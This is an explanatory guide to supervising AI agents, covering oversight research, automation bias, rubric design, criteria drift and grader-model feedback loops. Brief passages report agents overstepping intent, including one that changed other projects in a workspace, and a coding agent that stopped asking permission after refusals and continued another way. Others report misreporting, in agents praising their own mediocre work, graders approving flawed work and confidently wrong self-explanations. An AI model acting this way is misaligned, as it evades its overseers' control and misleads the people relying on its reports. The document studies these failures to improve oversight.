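# Supervising AI-assisted work: setting criteria, choosing between outputs and giving feedback

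## What a person still does when an AI does the work

When an AI system does the work, a person still has to supervise it by deciding what counts as good, approving or refusing steps, choosing between versions, finding errors and giving feedback. The AI system is usually a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from enormous amounts of existing text. In a chat assistant such as ChatGPT, the model answers a question and the person reads the answer. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools to search the web, open documents, run programs and edit files, often with nobody watching.

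Oversight is a person's ability to understand what an AI system is doing or has made, and to change, stop or reject it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how agents have made this harder. Older systems produced a single prediction or risk score, and the overseer judged whether it was right. A chat assistant's answer is longer and often has no single correct version to compare it with. An agent also takes many intermediate actions, faster than anyone can read them, and some, such as deleting a file or making a payment, take effect before there is any finished work to review. In most cases the overseer is also the user, who wanted a job done and now has to supervise it.

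### From request to delivery

Suppose a buyer at a small food company needs cardboard boxes and asks an agent to compare three suppliers and recommend one. The buyer can step in at several points, and research on programmers, who took up agents early, has named most of them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 software developers in July and August 2025 and sorts their oversight into four forms: control set in advance, planning together with the agent, monitoring during the work, and review afterwards. These forms fit the buyer's case well enough, although 12 of the 17 developers worked at the researchers' own company, and the categories came partly from the interview questions, which asked about work before, during and after a run.

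Control in advance means setting limits and giving instructions before making a request. The buyer can limit the agent to one folder of quotations and the public web, forbid it to send email, and leave a note asking for prices in euros without tax. Developers do this with settings, lists of forbidden actions and files of instructions. Some put much more effort into it than others. One kept updating a list of things the agent must never delete, while another used the default mode and had hardly looked at the configuration.

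The agent then responds with a plan to collect the price lists, read the terms, and score each supplier on price and delivery time. The buyer can now add facts the agent could not have known, such as that one of the three suppliers delivered late twice last spring. The developers drafted plans with their agents, split large tasks into small ones, and sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code themselves to show what they meant. They did this early because they expected to have less to review and fix later. They found it hard to judge how much to spell out, because an agent does not fill gaps as reliably as an experienced colleague would, but at some point explaining the work takes longer than doing it.

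While the agent is running, the buyer can read its log, stop it, or answer a permission prompt, such as a request to sign in to a supplier's customer portal. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that the developers they studied seldom watched the agent work. Most never looked at its reasoning unprompted, and they noticed trouble from indirect signs such as an unusually long run. There was little to watch because they mostly gave the agent small tasks, which it finished within about a minute.

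A year later, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of those surveyed, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, which seems to conflict with the earlier study. The survey also found that 50.5% set limits in advance, 52.3% check the result at the end, and 40.2% let the agent run with little active monitoring. The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because a person can step in when something looks wrong without following a log. Both studies also rely on self-reports.

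The buyer receives two pages with a table and a recommendation, and can check the prices against the quotations, correct the text, ask for another version or throw it out. The developers in the 2025 interviews talked about review after delivery more than any other form of supervision. One read and approved every line. Others accepted the work after a passing test or a quick skim. Several complained that they had to review the work again after each correction, because an agent that fixes one thing may change three others.

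A person can also use feedback on one task to guide later ones. If the table left out freight charges, for example, the buyer can have it corrected and also record that every future comparison must include freight. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate stage of supervision. The researchers observed 19 experienced developers and used the results to revise the engineer Thomas Sheridan's older account of how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots. Sheridan had five stages: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. In the last, the supervisor reflects on what happened and plans better next time. The revised account has seven stages and ends with "Update Assets", in which developers turn guidance they keep repeating into something the agent can reuse. Any mistake in that guidance also carries over to later tasks.

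### Correct, and what one wanted

The buyer reading the supplier comparison has to judge both whether it is correct and whether it is what they wanted. They can check that it is correct using quotations, calculations or tests, and a colleague or another program can do much of this checking. But every price may match its quotation, every sum may add up, and the recommendation may follow from the scores, when the buyer actually needed a supplier who could double deliveries before Christmas. Judging whether the comparison meets the buyer's needs takes somebody who knows what the purchase is for, including the parts of that purpose nobody has written down.

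A developer in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues described an agent that, when told about a trip from X to Y with a break at T, writes working code for only that trip. The developer wanted a program in which the length of the break could vary, which any experienced programmer would have guessed. Another participant argued that developers could stop reading an agent's code altogether if the tests captured everything the product manager or designer wanted. That condition is hard to meet, because a passing test only establishes that the code does what the test checks.

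An agent can also stay within its permissions and still do something the user didn't intend. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues about giving an agent access to a whole workspace and asking it to change one project. The agent changed other projects too, which its permissions allowed. Salerno and colleagues conclude that tools should separate what an agent may do from what the user intended. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) takes this further by proposing that interfaces organise the record of an agent's work around the user's "mandate", meaning the user's expectations for how the agent should carry out the task. On that view, an agent can deliver an accurate comparison and still fail the buyer, for example by haggling with a supplier in the company's name while preparing it.

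### What older research on automation found

Most of what researchers now write about supervising agents builds on earlier work on factories and cockpits. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) looked mainly at process plants, where computers had taken over the routine control of temperatures, flows and pressures. She argues that a designer who sees the human operator as unreliable and wants to remove them automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator with the rest. The operator's remaining tasks are an arbitrary collection, and they amount to checking that the automatic system is working and taking over when it is not.

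Taking over requires skill that fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level in a few smooth moves, whereas an inexperienced one overshoots and the process swings back and forth. An operator who has spent a long time only monitoring may have become inexperienced again, and has to take over when something is wrong and the job is harder than usual. Monitoring is also difficult. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep their visual attention on a display for no more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing them.

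For anyone reviewing AI work, the most awkward part of the argument is that the plant operator must supervise a computer that was installed because it makes decisions better or faster than the operator does. The operator therefore cannot check its decisions one by one, and can only judge from a distance whether they seem "acceptable". If human judgement was inadequate for making the decisions, it is unclear why it would be adequate for approving them.

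Not all of this applies to the buyer. A supplier comparison doesn't change while the buyer reads it, and there is no equipment to overheat. Bainbridge grants that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not short of time. But the central point, that taking away the easy parts of a task can make the difficult parts harder, does apply. Collecting three price lists and typing them into a table is dull, but it is how a buyer learns that one supplier charges for pallets. A buyer who reads only the finished table has to spot the missing pallet charge without having worked through the price lists. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the irony holds for agents generally, and that people lose the skills they need for oversight as they use the systems.

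Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion and to discount information that contradicts it. It results in overreliance, which means accepting an AI output that is wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On the mammograms with wrong suggestions, the share that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced radiologists it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so expertise helped, but they still rated more than half of these mammograms incorrectly. The researchers made up the suggestions and chose how often they were wrong, so the figures measure how people respond to supposed AI advice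 and do not predict error rates in a hospital.

Real language models also produce the effect, though less dramatically. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan worked through six cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Physicians given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those given recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases.

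A pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), suggests a smaller effect. Medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample, then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement, and in 29 the advice led them to correct a wrong one. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the advice was right, so it cannot be compared with the radiologists' figures. It may also matter that these experts had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's.

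A person who no longer does the work loses track of its current state, and is then slow or clumsy when they have to step in. This out-of-the-loop problem differs from automation bias, which spoils decisions even when evidence against the suggestion is available, because someone out of the loop may not know enough to decide at all. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must suddenly take over from an automatic system has no time to do this. One of the developers in the 2025 interviews had the same problem on a small scale. They wanted to make a trivial change to a program an agent had written, something like the font size, and spent "quite a bit of time" working out the code.

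### A working test of meaningful oversight

A usable test of meaningful oversight is whether the reviewer has the information, skill, time and authority to change the outcome, and sometimes does change it. Assigning a person to review an agent does not guarantee any of these.

To have enough information, the buyer needs to see the quotations as well as the agent's summary of them. An agent's own account is a weak substitute for the evidence. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent's explanation of why it did something was wrong about a tenth of the time, and that it sounded confident even then. A diligent reviewer can also lack the skill to judge the work. Another developer reviewed every line of a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and released it after finding that the lines "looked legit".

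People tend to skip checking AI output when they are short of time. A practitioner with three hours to deliver told Salerno and colleagues, "I'm not going to read anything." The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took a little extra effort.

The European Union's AI Act expects the people overseeing high-risk systems to be able to intervene in, override, reverse or disregard what a system produces. In everyday use, that authority can fail without an obvious sign. One practitioner refused several permission requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent then stopped asking and continued another way, and the practitioner could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals.

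The test needs its last clause because a reviewer can have all four and still not think. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) described prompting an AI system, approving its actions and telling it to fix things while paying attention only to whether the final result worked. Approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as permission prompts pile up, also makes reviewers less attentive. A hundred approvals in a row could mean that the work was flawless or that the reviewer didn't read it. Counting corrections and rejections helps to tell which, although a reviewer can also make pointless changes or introduce errors. Planting errors, as in the physicians' trial, is a more reliable check because somebody knows in advance what the reviewer should catch.

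The test doesn't require a person to read everything. Dhanorkar and colleagues defend their developers' shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can follow. Some participants in *Looks Fine to Me* deliberately chose not to evaluate low-priority work, which is probably sensible for a rough prototype. The buyer might likewise skip the table's formatting and the suppliers' company histories, but open the three quotations, find the pallet charge and change the recommendation.

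## Setting the criteria: how people decide what counts as good work

The buyer who found the missing pallet charge knew that some suppliers charge for pallets. The agent couldn't know that this mattered, because the request didn't mention it. A criterion is one stated condition that an output must meet, or that earns it points. Writing one down lets an agent, a colleague or a checking program use what the buyer knows. A rubric is a written set of criteria with a way of scoring each. Teachers have long marked essays with rubrics, and companies that build products on language models now use them to judge far more outputs than their staff could read. A buyer checking one report may only keep three or four conditions in mind, but has to work them out in much the same way.

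### From a wish to something checkable

Suppose the buyer wants "a comparison I can rely on". Two careful readers could disagree about whether a report meets that wish and have no way to settle it. It helps to ask what would make a comparison unreliable. The prices might not match the quotations, the totals might leave out freight, or the recommended supplier might be unable to double deliveries before Christmas. Each worry becomes a criterion once the buyer says what evidence would resolve it. The last one could become "the report cites written confirmation that the recommended supplier can double its deliveries in December".

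Knowledge of the subject counts most when setting criteria. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked dietitians, language models and others to write criteria for judging breakfast advice. One model's criterion called for a "detailed assessment" of the added sugar in a cereal. A dietitian's criterion was that the advice should recommend cereals with less than 20% of the recommended daily value of added sugar and at least 10% of the daily values of fibre and protein. Someone with no training in nutrition could apply the dietitian's criterion by reading the packet, but to apply the model's they would first have to decide what counts as detailed.

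People can agree on a criterion's wording and still disagree about what it means. For *EvalAssist* (2025), Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues had 15 practitioners at IBM write criteria for several tasks, including judging whether an invitation to an office Christmas party was inclusive. Some participants required the email to mention many cultures' holidays, and others required it to mention none. One related inclusion to money and checked that the gift exchange stayed within a $40 budget. A reader could apply any of these criteria consistently, but two colleagues who had agreed only on the word "inclusive" might pass opposite emails. They would probably notice the problem if they first wrote down one example that passes and one that fails.

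A vague criterion isn't always a mistake. Some participants in the study by Szymanski and colleagues left criteria broad on purpose, to mark a point that people needed to discuss. The buyer might do the same with "a supplier we would be happy to work with for years", which is hard to score but worth discussing with a colleague.

### Kinds of criteria

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes software for scoring outputs against rubrics, and its distinctions between types of criteria are useful for people too. A binary criterion is either met or not met, which suits a condition with a clear threshold, such as whether a price matches its quotation. A graded criterion has ordered levels and suits a quality that comes in degrees, such as how easy an argument is to follow. Each level needs a description, because otherwise people will score the same work differently. A third type has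 unordered categories, such as "too short", "about right" and "too long", and whoever writes the rubric decides the score for each category.

A negative criterion subtracts points for a particular fault in the output, such as a claim about a supplier with no source. Penalties matter most when an output could otherwise gain points by including everything. In *SLR-EVAL*, Hamblin, Song and colleagues (2026) tested agents on criticising real software design proposals and gave credit for each problem or remedy that matched the conclusions of the project's own experts. An agent could have gained credit by listing every problem it could think of, so the researchers subtracted points for statements that contradicted those conclusions. The penalty cut one agent's score from 0.304 to 0.223.

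A reader can skip the criteria and give the work a single overall score. This is quick and lets the reader respond to something no criterion mentions. But a buyer can't tell from a mark of 6 out of 10 whether to ask for corrected prices or a shorter text. Rao and Callison-Burch prefer separate scores for this reason, and because an impression of one quality can affect the judgement of another. For example, a well-written report can seem more accurate than it is.

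### Adding up the scores

Separate scores still have to lead to a decision, and the usual method is a weighted average. Each criterion *i* gets a value *v* between 0 and 1 and a weight *w* for its importance. In the version that Rao and Callison-Burch give, the score is

score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ) ÷ (the sum of the positive weights)

Negative criteria have negative weights, so meeting one lowers the numerator but doesn't change the denominator. Scores below 0 count as 0. An output that fully meets every positive criterion and has none of the listed faults scores 1.

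The buyer's rubric for the supplier comparison might look like this, with the results for one report filled in:

| Criterion | Kind | Weight | Value | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every price matches its quotation | Binary | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Totals include freight and pallet charges | Binary | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| The report cites written confirmation that the recommended supplier can double deliveries in December | Binary | 15 | 0 | 0 |
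| The reasons for the recommendation are easy to follow | Graded, five levels from 0 to 1 | 20 | 0.75 | 15 |
| The report fits on two pages | Binary | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| The report makes a claim about a supplier without a source | Negative | −10 | 0 | 0 |

The points add up to 80 and the positive weights to 100, so the score is 0.80. If the buyer accepts anything above 0.70, this report passes, even though it recommends a supplier who may leave the company without boxes at its busiest time. An average lets correct prices and a tidy layout make up for the missing confirmation, which they cannot do in practice.

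Giving the confirmation more weight would make this report fail, but it would also reduce the relative weight of the other essential criteria. If the buyer raises that weight from 15 to 45, the positive weights add up to 130 and the report's score falls to 80 ÷ 130, or about 0.62, which fails. But a report that has the confirmation and gets the prices wrong now collects 25 + 45 + 15 + 10 = 95 points, scores 0.73 and passes.

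The buyer can solve this with a pass/fail condition, marking the prices, the charges and the December confirmation as essential and rejecting any report that fails one of them, whatever its total score. The first report still scores 0.80, but the buyer returns it to the agent with a specific request. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) quotes a practitioner who similarly wanted to allow some criteria to fail while others "must absolutely pass".

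Such a condition has a cost if it also sets the score to zero. Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *PPT-EVAL*, ran into this while building a test of how well agents edit PowerPoint slides. An earlier test of web agents had used a strict rule, under which failing any critical item meant a score of zero. Gandhi and colleagues found that this often gave no credit to an agent that had done a good part of the job. They instead took the average over the critical items and subtracted a penalty of up to 0.3 for failures on the rest:

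score = average of critical items − 0.3 × (1 − average of non-critical items)

Again, anything below zero counts as zero. The buyer's report meets two of its three essential criteria, an average of 0.67, and averages 0.875 on ease of reading and length. Under the softer rule, it scores 0.67 − 0.3 × 0.125, or about 0.63. Under the strict rule, it scores zero, the same as a blank page. Zero is reasonable if the buyer is deciding whether to act on the report, but not if they want to know which of two failed drafts is closer to usable. The simplest approach is to record the total and the pass/fail result separately.

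A total score also depends on how levels are converted into numbers. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that scores writing on levels numbered from 1 upwards. It multiplies the level for each criterion by that criterion's weight, adds the results and divides by the number of levels. In the paper's example, four criteria with weights of 25, 20, 30 and 25 receive levels 3, 2, 3 and 3 out of 5, which gives (75 + 40 + 90 + 75) ÷ 5 = 56. The worst possible text would still score 20, because the lowest level is 1, not 0. If the lowest level earned 0% of the marks and the highest 100%, the same four judgements would give 45. A total therefore means little by itself, but it is useful for comparing outputs scored in the same way.

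### Criteria drift

So far the buyer has written the rubric before reading the report. Shankar and colleagues found that people have trouble working in that order. They had built EvalGen, a tool for people who run the same request on many inputs and need to catch bad results automatically. A language model suggests criteria, which the user can edit, delete or add to. The model then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, some as code and some as instructions for a grader, a language model that scores another model's output. Meanwhile, the user marks a sample of outputs with a thumbs up or down, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those marks.

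Nine practitioners who had built products with language models tried the tool for up to 40 minutes each. The outputs came from a model that had read 100 tweets and, for each, picked out up to three well-known people or things and described them in a sentence. Participants could have the tool suggest criteria, write their own, or grade some outputs first, which only two chose to do.

People's standards changed as they graded, which the researchers called criteria drift. Five of the nine participants both added criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they hadn't imagined and reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants started out failing any output in which the model had picked out something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Another participant, who said "I think it's hard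 to know until you see it," had to reconsider hashtags after noticing that the model sometimes copied "#Nike" and sometimes wrote "Nike".

People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out those criteria by grading. This makes some of the grades unreliable. One participant twice gave a bad mark to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier marks. Three found it hard to keep all their criteria in mind while giving a single thumbs up or down, and wanted to grade each criterion separately. When Shankar and colleagues asked participants whether the final checks matched their grades, the answers ran from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale. The researchers attributed the low ratings mainly to people being unsure of their own criteria.

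Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because participants were adapting their standards to the behaviour of a particular model, and a new model or a reworded request would start the process again. They compare this to courts, where new cases keep reshaping the standard. Forty minutes is too short to show whether they are right. Most participants were also judging a task the researchers had supplied, and people with no stake in a task may have looser standards than a buyer who has to live with the boxes. Still, not knowing what you wanted until you saw what you got is a familiar experience, and teachers have it too. Shankar and colleagues cite earlier research in which instructors updated their marking schemes as they came across common errors.

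### Learning, or fitting what happened to come up

The two participants who went from "all" to "most" may have lowered their standard to what the model could manage, rather than learned anything about good work. If the buyer reads five comparisons and none mentions December, they could conclude that asking for written confirmation is excessive, when in fact all five are inadequate.

Szymanski and colleagues recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and ten people who had used a dietitian or a tutor. Each participant first read a request, such as one for advice on losing weight, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then read three answers by different language models and revised or added criteria. The researchers also put five language models through the same two stages.

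Some of the later criteria were clearly improvements. One dietitian read an answer recommending the paleo diet and carb cycling, considered both potentially harmful, and added a criterion against them. Other additions followed the outputs more closely. After reading an answer that began by calling a cereal a poor choice, a dietitian wrote a criterion that answers should say so right away. The dietitians wrote no criteria about understandable wording before seeing any answers, and an average of 4.2 afterwards. The criteria from experts, users and models also became more alike at this stage, because they were all based on features of the same three answers.

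This led Szymanski and colleagues to ask how much of the change was real criteria drift and how much was overfitting. In machine learning, a system overfits when it matches its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. A person's criteria can overfit in the same way. The study couldn't settle the question because nobody applied the revised criteria to answers the participants hadn't seen. A preference for clear wording may well be a good criterion that people only think of when they read an unclear answer.

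*EvalAssist* offers more direct signs of overfitting. Its 15 participants ran 131 evaluations, adjusting their criteria until they were satisfied with how an AI evaluator applied them. When they scored outputs one at a time, their most common refinement, at 37%, was to make a definition more specific. Ashktorab and colleagues report that this often produced criteria that worked for one article's summary but would fail on others. For example, one participant, judging summaries of a news story about an auction, required the summary to describe a dress worn by Vivien Leigh, with its price and date.

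Some participants also changed their expected result to match the AI's judgement, often after reading its explanation. One said that the AI had applied their criterion more accurately than they had and had exposed gaps in a quick assessment. That could be true, but agreement is weak evidence that a grader shares a person's standards when the person has changed their expected result to match the grader's.

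One way to tell learning from overfitting is to try the revised criteria on outputs that weren't used to revise them. The wording of a criterion also gives a clue. A growing list of forbidden diets will miss the next fashionable one, but a criterion worded as the underlying objection, such as "does not recommend diets that are hard to keep up or cut out whole food groups", may catch it. Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write their criteria before they see any outputs. This doesn't stop drift, but it records what the experts thought mattered beforehand, so later changes are visible.

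### Help with writing a rubric

Bai and colleagues tested whether feedback from a language model helps people write better rubrics. They asked 36 people, nearly all students, to write two rubrics from scratch, one for social media advertisements and one for student speeches. Three groups of 12 each received a different kind of feedback. The first group saw an overall score and a general comment on their draft. The second saw scores on three criteria: whether the rubric covered the task, had distinct levels and used descriptive wording. Both groups could also ask a chatbot for suggestions. The third group used iRULER, which showed the same three scores and, on request, explained why the draft had received a score and why it hadn't received a higher one. It could also produce an improved version of the whole rubric, which the user could adopt with one click.

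The rubrics written with iRULER scored 83.1 out of 100 on average, compared with 77.4 for the group that saw unexplained scores and 76.8 for the group that saw general comments. However, a language model gave those scores. In a companion experiment on revising essays, two English tutors marked a sample of the essays, and their marks agreed well with the model's, but no human expert marked the rubrics. People using iRULER could also adopt a rubric that a model had written, so part of the six-point lead may exist because the scoring model gave higher marks to model-written text. On the three separate criteria, the differences between the groups were too small to be statistically reliable.

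Participants' ratings of the feedback may be more useful. On a scale from −3 to +3, they rated the helpfulness of iRULER at 2.3, general comments at 1.7 and unexplained scores at 1.1. Unexplained scores seem to frustrate people more than general comments do.

Another six people wrote a rubric in iRULER, used it on a piece of writing, and could then go back and change it, which they did about twice on average. One discovered that their criterion for organisation was also measuring grammar, and narrowed it to structure. Another found it "incredibly valuable" to grade with the rubric straight away because its flaws showed up at once, but said that judging the rubric and the essay together felt like their brain "splitting in two". People found the faults in their criteria by using them, as they did with EvalGen, though the process was tiring. The group was small and there was no other group to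 compare it with.

### Criteria that a model drafts

People who find criteria hard to write can have a model suggest some, as the tool EvalGen does. Eight of the nine people who tried it were pleasantly surprised by how well its suggestions matched what they wanted, and one said the suggestions helped with writer's block. Participants typically deleted some suggestions and added one or two criteria of their own.

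That editing seems to matter. Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with an earlier system that chose its criteria with no human input, using 100 product descriptions that were supposed to leave out anything negative from customer reviews. The earlier system used nine checks and caught 49% of the bad descriptions. EvalGen, with criteria chosen by a person, used four checks and caught 73%. Both systems wrongly rejected 39% of the good descriptions, which would be a nuisance in daily use. The researchers also chose the criteria themselves, which makes the test favourable to EvalGen.

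Szymanski and colleagues found that the criteria models wrote mostly restated the request in general terms. When shown actual answers, the models wrote criteria about what the answers contained, while the dietitians and teachers also wrote criteria about what was missing or wrong. Some of the models' criteria contradicted the experts'. For a pupil stuck on an equation, a teacher wanted the answer to stop after one hint, but a model's criteria required a breakdown of the next steps. A dietitian wanted answers to avoid the term "glycemic index", but a model's criteria required them to explain it. The models date from 2024 and were given deliberately simple instructions, so current ones would probably do better.

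The rubrics in the more recent *SLR-EVAL* record what expert reviewers had said about 58 design proposals for software such as Linux and Kubernetes. Three language models from different companies each extracted criteria from the experts' discussions. A model merged the three lists, another pass checked every criterion for faults such as covering two things at once, and a further pass corrected them. Researchers then compared the resulting 1,709 criteria with the original discussions, giving each criterion two independent reviews. They changed or removed 412 (24%), revising 195, splitting 96, merging 46 and dropping 75.

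So about three-quarters of the criteria survived, which would have saved a lot of writing. But the models had an easy version of the job, since experts had already said what mattered and the models only had to record it, whereas the buyer's knowledge about December isn't in any document. The 24% also counts only faults in the criteria the models wrote, so it would leave out an important point that all three had overlooked.

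Current models are poor at noticing omissions. In the main test of *SLR-EVAL*, 23 agents, including some running on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, looked for flaws in the original proposals. They did worst on omissions, finding 22.8% of them on average, although omissions made up 58% of the flaws the experts had raised. Drafting a rubric is a different task from criticising a design, but it also depends on noticing what has been left out.

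Language models drafted the rubrics for Gandhi and colleagues' 120 PowerPoint tasks, and six people then corrected them in two rounds, testing each one on slides at different stages of completion. This took about 150 hours, or an hour and a quarter per task, and the researchers still found faults to fix when they later tried a sample of the rubrics on slides that people had edited. Much of the work went into program code that inspects the slides, so a rubric in plain words should take less time. An hour and a quarter is probably too long to spend on a rubric for one supplier comparison, but it could be worthwhile for a report that an agent will produce every week.

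### Draft, grade, revise, regrade

Suppose the buyer has an agent compare suppliers for everything the company purchases. The evidence supports having the buyer write a short list of criteria and mark the essential ones before reading any reports or asking a model for ideas. A model can then suggest additions. In this order, the model's suggestions are less likely to displace criteria based on what only the buyer knows.

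The next step is to grade a sample of reports one criterion at a time and note the reason for each failure. One person who tried EvalGen thought everyone should have to look at 20 examples first. Nobody has shown that 20 is the right number, and variety probably matters more. Ashktorab and colleagues recommend showing people outputs from different contexts so that their criteria don't fit only one. For the buyer, this means grading reports on boxes, flour and cleaning services, including some that went badly.

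While grading, the buyer will think of changes to the criteria, and should check whether each one applies to the work in general or only to the report being graded. "Mentions the pallet charge" would be useless for a cleaning contract, but "totals include every charge in the quotation" would apply there too. The buyer should look again at any change that makes a criterion easier to meet, because they may have got used to poor reports.

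After revising the standard, the buyer has to grade the earlier reports again, since the first few marks reflect the old one. Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, built a related routine into a tool for people who write instructions for language models. When the user finds a bad output, they label it and write down why it is bad. The tool generates similar cases for them to label, adds them all to a growing set of tests, and reruns the set each time the user changes the instructions. The user can then see whether a change that fixed one case has broken another. In a study, 16 people wrote more detailed instructions, built larger test sets and changed the model's behaviour more consistently with this tool than with a simpler one. The buyer can get some of the same benefit from a folder of old reports with notes on what was wrong with them.

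It also helps to set a few reports aside and grade them only when the rubric seems finished. If the rubric passes a report the buyer wouldn't act on, a criterion is missing or an essential one isn't marked as essential. For a single request, the procedure is just to write down three conditions before opening the report and ask afterwards whether reading it suggested a fourth.

The buyer can stop grading, at least for a while, when a round no longer changes any decision. Goals can shift even while an agent is working, and a new model may make mistakes the old one never did. When the company starts buying glass jars, the rubric won't cover breakages until the buyer reads a report that leaves them out.

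## Letting a second model apply the criteria

The buyer now has a rubric for supplier comparisons and an agent that will write a comparison every week. Applying the rubric to every draft by hand would take up much of the time the agent saves, so the buyer might have a grader model do it. In May 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began offering this arrangement to developers as "outcomes", a feature of its agent service Claude Managed Agents.

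### How the loop runs

As Anthropic's *Define outcomes* explains, the user sends a description of the finished work and a rubric. The agent produces a draft, and the system starts a grader with its own context, so the grader can read the draft and the rubric but none of the agent's reasoning. The grader scores each criterion separately and explains which ones failed. The agent receives that explanation and revises the draft, which is then graded again. The loop ends when the draft satisfies the rubric or after a set number of rounds, three by default and 20 at most. It also ends if the user interrupts it or if the rubric doesn't fit the work, for example because the rubric contradicts the description.

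In a worked example from *Outcomes*, a guide for developers, Nowicki and Bhat (2026) asked an agent for a one-page brief on the economics of fast-charging stations for electric cars. Their rubric listed seven topics and what counted as covering each one. The grader also had to open every cited page, find the quoted words and judge whether they supported the claim.

The first draft failed on two topics. It described the fees that utilities charge for peak demand without giving a figure, and it took a charging company's net loss from a news site, although the rubric required the company's annual or quarterly report. The agent added a figure and found a document for the net loss on the US financial regulator's website. The grader rejected this document because it was a press release that the company had filed with the regulator. The third draft passed 13 minutes after the start. A reader in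 a hurry or a grader with a looser rubric would probably have accepted the press release because it was on the regulator's website.

An agent could check its own work against the same rubric, but an engineer at Anthropic who built a similar loop for designing websites and apps found that agents praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. A separate grader was lenient too, and in early runs it found real problems and then approved the work anyway. But it was easier to correct than an agent grading itself. Over several rounds, the engineer read the grader's logs, looked for verdicts they disagreed with and rewrote its instructions.

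Nowicki and Bhat warn that a grader will approve everything by default. If the rubric only requires a brief to cover a topic, the grader can find a paragraph on the topic and pass the brief without opening a source. They recommend making the grader produce evidence for each pass, such as a figure or a page it has opened.

### What a grader can settle

Anthropic's documentation includes a sample rubric for a discounted cash flow model, a spreadsheet that estimates a company's value from forecasts of its future cash. One of its 12 criteria requires revenue data from the last five fiscal years, which a grader can check by counting the years in the file. Another requires growth assumptions to be "explicitly stated and reasonable". The grader can check that the assumptions are stated, but whether 9% growth a year is reasonable depends on the company, its market and how cautious the user wants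 to be. The grader will still return a verdict, and a result of "all 12 criteria met" doesn't show how carefully it assessed the growth rate.

The user can replace some of these judgements with a rule. The sample rubric does this for growth in the distant future, which must not exceed the economy's long-term growth. For nearer years, the user could require the model to show each assumed growth rate beside the company's average for the past five years. The grader would check that the comparison is there, and the user would decide whether the difference is justified.

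### How much the loop improves the work

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that task success was up to 10 points higher for agents using outcomes than for agents in an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest tasks. Success improved by 8.4% for Word files and 10.1% for PowerPoint files. These results come from Anthropic's own tests and internal benchmarks, and the announcement doesn't include the number of tasks or how Anthropic judged success.

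Researchers outside Anthropic have also found gains from feedback based on a rubric. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 129 programming tasks from real users' sessions with coding agents and tested 19 combinations of model and agent software on them. After one revision guided by a rubric, scores rose by an average of 10.05 percentage points. Agents that only received the original request again improved less, so the feedback itself seems to have helped. But in the 18 combinations with results for individual tasks, about a fifth of the revisions lowered the score.

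The same grader scored the work before and after revision, which may exaggerate the gain. Rao and Callison-Burch found a smaller gain when they used a different grader. They had used one grader's feedback to rewrite the instructions of an agent that reviews scientific papers, and the agent's score from that grader rose from 0.47 to 0.85. When a different grader scored a fresh set of reviews, the score rose from 0.58 to 0.74, less than half as much.

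### Testing a grader against human grades

Before relying on a grader, the buyer can grade a sample of reports and compare those verdicts with the grader's. Shankar and colleagues use two measures for this in EvalGen. Coverage is the share of outputs a person judged bad that the grader also fails, and the false failure rate is the share of outputs the person judged good that the grader fails.

EvalGen combines the two into an alignment score, the harmonic mean of coverage and the share of good outputs that pass:

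alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − false failure rate) ÷ (coverage + 1 − false failure rate)

The harmonic mean is low whenever either part is low. A grader that passes everything has a coverage of 0, so its alignment is 0. One that fails everything has perfect coverage but a false failure rate of 1, so its alignment is also 0. With simple accuracy, a grader that passes everything would score 90% if only 10% of outputs were bad.

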